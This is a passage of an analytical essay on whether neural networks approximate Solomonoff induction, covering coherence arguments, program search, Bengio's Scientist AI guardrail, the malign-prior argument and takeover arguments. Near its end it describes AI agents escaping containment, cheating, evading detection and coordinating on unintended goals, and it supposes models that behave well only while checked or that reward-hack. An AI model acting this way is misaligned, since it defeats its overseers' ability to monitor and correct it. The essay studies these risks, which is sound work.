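Stefano Soatto, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, uses Solomonoff's theory mainly for the claim about the future. In *Solomonic learning*, he asks where language models are heading as they grow, and proposes that the theory may help researchers foresee and guide the limits of scaling. In a later essay, *Intelligence isn't about parameter count. It's about time*, he argues that models become less insightful as they grow larger, and that developers need to reduce the time models spend on inference if the models are to keep learning. This concern with time departs substantially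 from Solomonoff's ideal, which does not penalize slow programs.

Some researchers keep the preference for simplicity but not the universal prior. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson recommends building models that are as flexible as possible, with a mild preference for simple explanations that reflects what the developer believes about the data. He argues that making a model more expressive can strengthen its bias towards simplicity, and he links compression closely to intelligence. This approach to model design is Bayesian, and it works whether or not one thinks of the model as searching through programs.

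### Sceptics and other frameworks

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of current language models, held while he was Meta's chief AI scientist that making them bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus also reject the idea that scaling alone is enough, and recommend combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Both positions count against the forecast that larger language models will become ideal reasoners, but neither is about whether an ideal reasoner would be Bayesian.

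The deep learning researcher Jacob Buckman attacks the picture more directly. Buckman, in *Where Bayes Falls Short*, argues that deep learning is the best model of intelligence we have, and that Bayes' theorem can't explain most of the learning that networks do. He starts from Simpson's paradox, in which regrouping the same data reverses the conclusion. Suppose two treatments have these recovery rates:

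| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 360 of 900 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All cases | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |

A does better in each group, but B does better overall, because doctors gave A mostly to severe cases. Someone who ignores severity will update in favour of B, while someone who takes it into account will update in favour of A, even if both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

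A Bayesian can answer that this only shows the need for a good model, and that a neural network is just a very flexible one. Solomonoff's list includes every computable way of grouping the patients. Bayes' rule can therefore still serve as a standard, but Buckman has a point about practice. Much of what a network learns is which groupings to use, while a Bayesian with a short list of hypotheses has to choose the groupings beforehand. "Most of the learning" still seems too strong. Small networks trained by gradient descent in experiments by Mingard and colleagues arrived at much the same functions as a Bayesian sampler.

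Griffiths et al. (2024), cognitive scientists who use Bayesian models, accept that the major breakthroughs in machine learning came from ever larger networks and datasets rather than from better Bayesian methods. They deny that this undermines Bayes' rule as a tool for understanding human thought. Bayes' rule and neural networks are compatible if the rule specifies what a good answer to a problem would be and the network produces one. On that reading, the rule is a standard that at best also describes how the system behaves.

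Not all statisticians want Bayesian inference everywhere either. Gelman (2016), a leading Bayesian statistician, sketched an animal-like brain with black-box deep learning algorithms for solving problems and an approximately Bayesian "executive functioning organ" for making sense of their results. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a system designed around Bayesian predictions. In both proposals, engineers would have to add the Bayesian reasoning, which suggests that neither man thinks ordinary training supplies enough of it.

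Philosophers of induction offer descriptions of language models that don't involve a prior over programs. Pietsch interprets the models through variational induction, which finds causes by changing one circumstance at a time and checking whether the outcome changes. In "she sat on the bank of the river", replacing "river" with "company" changes what "bank" probably means, while replacing "she" with "he" doesn't. He sees attention as a way of finding the words that make such a difference when they are far apart in a text. His account competes with the Bayesian description of how the models work, but doesn't challenge the Bayesian ideal as a standard. Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives much guidance even as a standard.

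Tom Zahavy objects to the idea that science is compression. Gradient Flow's *What Comes After Language Models* summarizes his position paper as arguing that current systems are increasingly good at finding patterns and working out consequences, but mostly can't propose a new kind of explanation. His main example is general relativity. Newton's theory predicted so well that a system minimizing prediction error would have gained little by replacing it. A tiny adjustment to Newton's formula would have removed its small error in Mercury's orbit. The objection doesn't apply to Solomonoff's predictor, which includes every computable theory from the start. A real system has to generate the theory first, so Zahavy's argument weighs against forecasts that treat good prediction as enough for scientific discovery.

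### What the field takes for granted

Furman, who argues that deep learning is a form of program synthesis, says the average practitioner still thinks of networks as black boxes that approximate functions. In his account, theorists know pieces of the argument under different names, and many know of Solomonoff induction but don't connect it with deep learning. At the leading laboratories, among people who study the insides of networks and among those close to Solomonoff's field, he says the claim that deep learning does "something like Solomonoff induction" wouldn't surprise anyone, though few would defend it in public and even fewer think anyone could make it precise.

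This is the impression of one person who believes the hypothesis and presumably talks a lot with others who do. But it fits the public record, in which endorsements from the laboratories come mostly from talks and interviews. Furman also says there is no scientific consensus he could point to. He thinks the disagreement affects forecasts, because someone who accepts the hypothesis has less reason to expect a hard ceiling on scaling, though there could still be practical limits.

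Anecdotes suggest that AIXI had a mixed reputation well before language models. When the statistician Olle Häggström introduced it to his readers, he wrote only that it is "sometimes claimed" to be of central importance in research on general AI (Haggstrom, 2013). In the early 2010s a blogger interviewed AI researchers about risk and added a question on whether they knew of formal ideals such as AIXI. In the discussion below *Q&A with experts on risks from AI*, one commenter warned that even some open-minded machine learning researchers regarded AIXI as silly. The comment is hearsay, and the blogger's question was about familiarity with AIXI rather than agreement with it.

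Bayes' rule is much more established in the field than Solomonoff's prior. The chapter on reasoning in the AAAI report describes Bayes' theorem as the basis of many methods in machine learning and statistics, and cites standard textbooks on probabilistic reasoning by Judea Pearl and by Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman. Those books teach inference over variables that a person has chosen, which is very different from Solomonoff's sum over all programs. Conference papers do cite Solomonoff, but usually for the general idea that a machine could learn by finding programs. Specialists in Bayesian deep learning complain that their annual symposium attracts fewer junior researchers than it used to.

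Nobody seems to have counted how often the laboratories' technical reports mention the ideal. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-4.5, at least, open in a very different tone from Selsam's remarks. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the model's gains to scaling up unsupervised learning, and the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the model's training methods. Such reports exist to describe a product and its risks, so an author who fully accepted Solomonoff's theory might still have no reason to mention it.

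The link between prediction and compression is the part of the theory that has clearly entered daily practice. In the passages that Lockwood transcribes, OpenAI's researchers say that the main way to judge a pretrained model is by how well it compresses good text it hasn't seen. They test this on the company's internal code, because they know it isn't on the internet. A researcher can rely on that test without believing that the network is Bayesian or looks for short programs.

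## What do current methods imply about future systems?

An AI system may become more Bayesian as it improves, even if its developers don't think of it as Bayesian. Some people expect this because departures from the Bayesian ideal reduce performance. Others expect future systems to stay uneven, superhuman at some tasks and weak at others. Developers may also combine neural networks with explicit searches for programs, or design systems to do Bayesian reasoning. More than one of these forecasts could be right, since a network that writes and tests programs could still be very uneven.

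### Does competence force coherence?

The usual argument that capable systems will approach the ideal agent concerns coherence. An agent is coherent if its choices maximize the expected value of some utility function. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a dollar for each swap to a fruit they like better. A trader can sell them three swaps in a row, collect three dollars and leave them with the fruit they started with.

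The essay *there are no coherence theorems* sets out the argument in three steps. First, theorems supposedly show that an agent without a utility function is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards in some respect and better in none. Second, sufficiently advanced agents won't choose such strategies. Third, sufficiently advanced agents will therefore be coherent. People who make this argument often add that coherent agents are likely to seek power and resist shutdown.

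The essay denies that such theorems exist. The best known of the theorems people cite, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives four conditions under which an agent's preferences fit an expected utility:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
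- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it makes no difference.

The theorem does not involve losing money, so getting from it to the forecast requires a separate argument that an agent that breaks a condition can be led into a loss, as the fruit buyer was.

Completeness is the hardest condition to defend in this way. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, its preferences are incomplete. A trader could then offer it the album in exchange for the egg and the dollar, and afterward offer the egg alone in exchange for the album. An agent that accepts both trades loses a dollar.

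The agent can avoid the loss by never choosing something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It then accepts the album and keeps it. The essay shows that an agent with transitive preferences can follow this rule without ever acting against them, provided it knows which trades are coming and can reason ahead.

The essay's objection succeeds against the claim of proof, because an agent can avoid guaranteed losses without having a utility function. Coherence also rules out very little. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, citing the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that ranks that exact history above all others. For example, a machine that prints random letters is coherent if its utility function ranks printing exactly those letters highest.

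Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments still imply some pressure towards pursuing goals consistently. This is more plausible than claiming a proof, but the pressure may be weak. If an inconsistency costs an agent three dollars once in a million decisions, removing it saves 0.0003 cents per decision. Finding it could cost more, since even 500 possible outcomes form about 20.7 million triples in which the agent's preferences might form a cycle. Measurements are also mixed, since larger language models state more consistent preferences, but models' errors become less consistent as their tasks get longer.

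Even a sound coherence argument wouldn't lead to Solomonoff induction. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 60% will pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't, and so loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Similar bets guarantee a loss for anyone who updates by a rule other than Bayes'. But such bets don't rule out any coherent prior, including the dogmatic one that makes AIXI do nothing forever. Pressure towards coherence could therefore produce an agent that updates correctly from a terrible prior.

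### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that minds lie on a single scale from narrow software through humans to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are countless kinds of goals and environments, so anyone who ranks two minds has to decide how much each kind counts.

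Suppose an AI system scores 95 in mathematics, 90 in programming and 20 in handling objects, while a person scores 40, 30 and 90. If the three skills count equally, the system leads 68 to 53. If handling objects counts for half the total and the other skills for a quarter each, the person leads 62.5 to 56.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there is no neutral scale for intelligence. Legg and Hutter try to provide one by defining intelligence as performance across many environments, with simpler environments given more weight. But those weights depend on the choice of universal computer, so Solomonoff's theory doesn't supply a neutral scale.

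Some researchers call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, even within one field. Their main example is image classifiers. Changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make a classifier name the wrong object. Some critics have taken this as proof that classifiers understand nothing, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that they respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. On this view, a network and a brain use different methods that agree on most pictures and fail on different ones, as people do with optical illusions.

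It follows that a system can make bizarre mistakes and still have general ability, or score high on an IQ test without having it, which seems right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as their architecture differs from that of machines. This is less convincing. If the best human scores 100 on each of two tasks, a system that scores 300 on one and 101 on the other is very uneven but still superhuman at both. Their argument is conceptual, so it can't establish whether the remaining gaps are closing.

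A firmer argument that future systems will stay bounded is that no physical machine can run Solomonoff induction. This limit only rules out reaching the ideal, and it applies to people too, so it gives no reason to expect people to remain better than AI systems at any task.

### Networks that search for programs

A developer can get closer to Solomonoff's idea by having a network write many candidate programs for a problem and having ordinary software run and score them. The software returns the best programs and their errors to the network, which then writes new candidates. The loop continues until the score stops improving or the budget runs out.

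The network makes good programs more probable. If it writes a correct program once in 10,000 attempts, 50,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one correct program. A blind search through all 100-bit programs might need 10³⁰ attempts. The loop is therefore like Levin search with a learned prior that gives the right program a weight of about 2⁻¹³ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Results so far depend on how quickly a computer can check candidate solutions. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that methods using such checks have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In biology, laboratories have confirmed several findings produced by AI systems, but the evidence that these systems can go from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. A computer that checks a program in a millisecond can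 test 10,000 candidates in ten seconds. At one experiment per week, testing 10,000 hypotheses in sequence would take 192 years, and each experiment might settle only part of the question.

Zenil and colleagues also see checking as the bottleneck. If the same family of models proposes the changes, sets the goals and judges the results, the score may rise only because the models agree with one another more. Either a separate symbolic module or a network that builds and tests explicit programs or equations would meet the researchers' requirement.

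They add that the outside correction can make up a shrinking share of the training data, as long as the share doesn't shrink too fast. In their simplified model, which ignores errors from finite samples, each generation learns from a mixture of its predecessor's output and real data. If real data make up one half of the first mixture, one third of the second, one quarter of the third and so on, only a hundredth of the original error is left after 99 generations. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half the error remains forever.

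### Solving puzzles by compression

CompressARC is a more direct test of the preference for short programs. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built it for ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids related by a hidden rule, such as shifting objects to the right, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. CompressARC is a network with 76,000 weights that trains from scratch on each puzzle, using no other data.

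Liao and Gu imagine a program that prints the entire puzzle, with anything at all in place of the missing grid. The shortest such program should make use of the hidden rule, so it will probably fill the gap correctly. They can't search all programs, so they use a template. It contains a list of random numbers z, a network that turns z into a probability for each colour in each cell, and a code that picks out the actual colours. Gradient descent then lowers an estimate of the description's length:

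$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \log p_\theta(\text{known grids}\mid z)$$

The first term is the information stored in z. A number in z that can take any value from a standard bell curve adds nothing to this term. Setting it to about 2, with a spread of 0.1, adds 5.5 bits. The second term is the log loss on the known grids. The loss doesn't include the missing grid, so the network can fill it in based on its compressed description.

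In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to their direction from the centre. After 50 steps, CompressARC had copied the lines between the boxes. After 350 steps it had matched colours with directions, and by 1,500 it rarely made a mistake. Only 4 of the 18 arrays of numbers in z still held information, and one of them linked each colour to a direction.

CompressARC took about 20 minutes per puzzle and could make two guesses. The table compares it with other methods.

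| Method | Training data | Puzzles solved | Puzzle set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard image network | The puzzle itself | 0.75% | Public evaluation |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% | Public evaluation |
| HRM, a network for such puzzles | ARC-AGI puzzles | 40.3% | Public evaluation |
| Brute-force search for rules | None | 40% | Private evaluation |
| OpenAI's o3, in 2024 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% | Semi-private evaluation |

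The comparison with the standard network is striking because both had only the puzzle to learn from. But Liao and Gu designed CompressARC's architecture specifically for these puzzles. For instance, rotating the grids or swapping the colours doesn't change how it treats a puzzle. They used the training puzzles to work out which features would help, so some knowledge of the puzzles entered through the design.

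The loss also leaves out the network's weights, which the imagined program would have to contain. At 16 bits each, 76,000 weights take up 1.2 million bits, while eight 10 × 10 grids in ten colours take up about 2,700 bits uncompressed, so the complete program would be far longer than the puzzle. CompressARC shows that a network trained to compress, with a well-chosen inductive bias, can find a rule from two or three examples. It doesn't find the shortest program, and it produces one network per puzzle rather than a Bayesian mixture.

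Developers can already use program search wherever they have a good test, without first solving Bayesian inference. The main objection to expecting much from it is that many important questions have no reliable test that is easy to run. A network may also learn to exploit a flawed test, as in reward hacking.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to build Bayesian reasoning into a system deliberately. His design, Scientist AI, is meant to explain the world and answer questions without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides the design into a world model and an inference machine.

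The world model proposes theories τ that could explain the data D and estimates the posterior probability of each one. The inference machine answers a question x by averaging over the theories:

$$P(y\mid x,D) = \sum_{\tau} P(y\mid x,\tau)\,P(\tau\mid D)$$

No computer can list every theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate this average, another case of amortised inference. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that the system needs only enough real data to identify the leading theories, which he argues is much less than it would take to train a network directly on observed questions and answers.

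Averaging over theories matters most when the system acts as a guardrail for another AI. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, and three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Under these theories, the chance that a proposed action causes serious harm is 0.1%, 5% and 90%. If the guardrail used only the most probable theory, it would allow the action. If it uses the weighted average, it blocks the action, because the average is 1.44%, most of which comes from the third theory, even though that theory is probably false.

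Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the design. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it started in June 2025. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports initial funding of $30 million and a team of over a dozen researchers. Bengio said at the time that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hoped that demonstrating the method would persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models.

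In July 2026 his team published a mathematical safety case, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarizes. The system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain what people write without adopting their beliefs and aims. Training also never rewards it for what its answers cause in the world. If a false forecast of a bank's failure caused a run that made the bank fail, training would not reward the predictor for making the forecast come true. When the larger system needs to search or use tools, separate code that people can inspect does so. LawZero argues that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers.

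This argument concerns dishonesty, but a guardrail can also fail through ordinary error. The inference machine is still a trained network, which can be very close to a Bayesian mixture on average but far from it on rare questions, such as whether a new kind of plan could cause a catastrophe. *AI and World Models* suggests checking the system's work with methods other than AI, since verifying a Bayesian inference is easier than making one. Such a check can confirm that the 1.44% follows from the three theories, but it can't show whether the system left out a fourth.

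### Which arguments about risk need the picture?

Some arguments that advanced AI is dangerous rely on part of the Bayesian picture. One is that AI will seek power because any advanced agent maximizes expected utility. This depends on the coherence argument, and is weaker if future systems are inconsistent. Another is that people couldn't safely confine a superintelligence because it would infer how the world works from very little data. This depends on a forecast like Yudkowsky's about the falling apple, and is weaker if future systems need a great deal of data.

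In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign", meaning that minds inside some of its hypotheses could manipulate the predictions. This is the argument that depends most directly on the Bayesian picture. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the reasoning in detail.

Because the universal prior ignores running time, a short program that simulates a universe gets a lot of weight. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He guesses that a program for a universe that produces intelligent life might need only 10 to 1,000 bytes. Its inhabitants could work out that their universe is one of Solomonoff's hypotheses. They could then simulate people elsewhere who use Solomonoff induction for important decisions, and arrange for part of their universe to display the data those people see.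 The program that simulates their universe would predict correctly until a decision the inhabitants cared about, and then give whatever prediction served their aims.

Such a program competes with an ordinary description of the world. Suppose the ordinary description needs 500 bits for the laws of physics and 300 bits to specify which camera the data come from. The program needs 550 bits for the other universe and the place where its inhabitants display their data, and 200 bits to specify which decision they are simulating. The program is then 50 bits shorter and has about 10¹⁵ times as much weight. If specifying the decision takes 300 bits instead, the ordinary description has about 10¹⁵ times as much weight as the program.

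Xu thinks the manipulators could save bits because they need to simulate only important decisions made with particular universal computers. Nobody knows the actual numbers, but Xu roughly guesses that they care about one computer in a million to one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand, which would save them 30 to 40 bits.

Critics object that the manipulation would require too many conditions to hold. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* lists them, including a universe with simple laws, life that evolves fairly early, huge computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. The essay nevertheless finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument. It attributes the problem to Solomonoff's predictor not accounting for the possibility that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. It tentatively concludes that the prior probably isn't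 malign in practice.

In another objection, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that the manipulators would have to understand the universal prior well enough to control it without being powerful enough to use it. A defender replies that algorithms for the same task often differ greatly in efficiency, so the manipulators might manage with a method that needs less computation. They are also limited by the regret bound. If the ordinary description is 800 bits long, Solomonoff's predictor can lose at most 800 bits more than that description does. This rules out endless manipulation, but could still allow one confident mistake at a critical moment, since that could add far fewer than 800 bits to the loss.

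The argument about the universal prior doesn't carry over literally to trained networks. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token and can't simulate a universe, and gradient descent would have to reach such a simulation through small improvements. Some researchers think a more general version still applies. If a learner has a poor inductive bias, it may predict best by developing a better reasoner inside itself, and that reasoner may have its own goals. The reasoner could predict well while people can check its answers, then stop predicting well when they can't. This may be possible, but it has little to do with the universal prior and depends on what real networks learn in training.

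Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, base their argument on real networks in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted, because engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights but not what the finished weights do. Training rewards useful behaviour, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman system to end up with goals that nobody intended and to pursue them at humanity's expense.

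Their argument assumes that future systems will pursue goals competently enough to defeat human opposition, and that training won't reliably produce the intended goals. It doesn't need the universal prior or exact Bayesian updating. The opacity of networks only partly supports the second assumption. If developers can't read a system's goals, they can't confirm that the goals are safe, but that isn't evidence that the goals are bad.

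Recent systems provide more direct evidence. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on goals that nobody had specified, such as cyberattacks. LawZero argues that systems can acquire unwanted goals because developers first train them to imitate people and then reward them for answers that users approve of. If that is right, this danger can arise in systems that aren't close to the ideal reasoner.

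### What capability trends show

AI systems improved quickly up to late 2026, as the results on ARC-AGI-3 show. But rising scores are weak evidence about which forecast is right, because all of them allow for rapid progress. Suppose someone assumes that exactly one of the four forecasts is right and gives each a 25% chance. If the probability of rapid progress under the four forecasts is 90%, 80%, 90% and 70%, observing it changes their chances to about 27%, 24%, 27% and 21%.

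The trends count against claims that a particular weakness, such as difficulty with unfamiliar games, is permanent, but they aren't evidence that unevenness is disappearing. Claude Opus 5, for example, had mixed results on Ning's private games. Developers also work hardest on the weaknesses that popular tests reveal, so scores on those tests may improve faster than other abilities.

How the systems get their results is more informative than their scores. Astra plays the maze game by writing and repairing programs, which fits the program-search forecast, the best supported of the four for tasks with clear tests. Researchers could easily check how much the programs matter by removing the model's ability to run code and measuring how far its performance falls. To show convergence on the ideal, each new model would have to come closer than the last to the Bayesian answer on tasks where that answer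 is known, especially unusual ones. The prospects of Scientist AI depend mostly on whether anyone pays to train it at full scale, which can't be learned from benchmarks of other systems.
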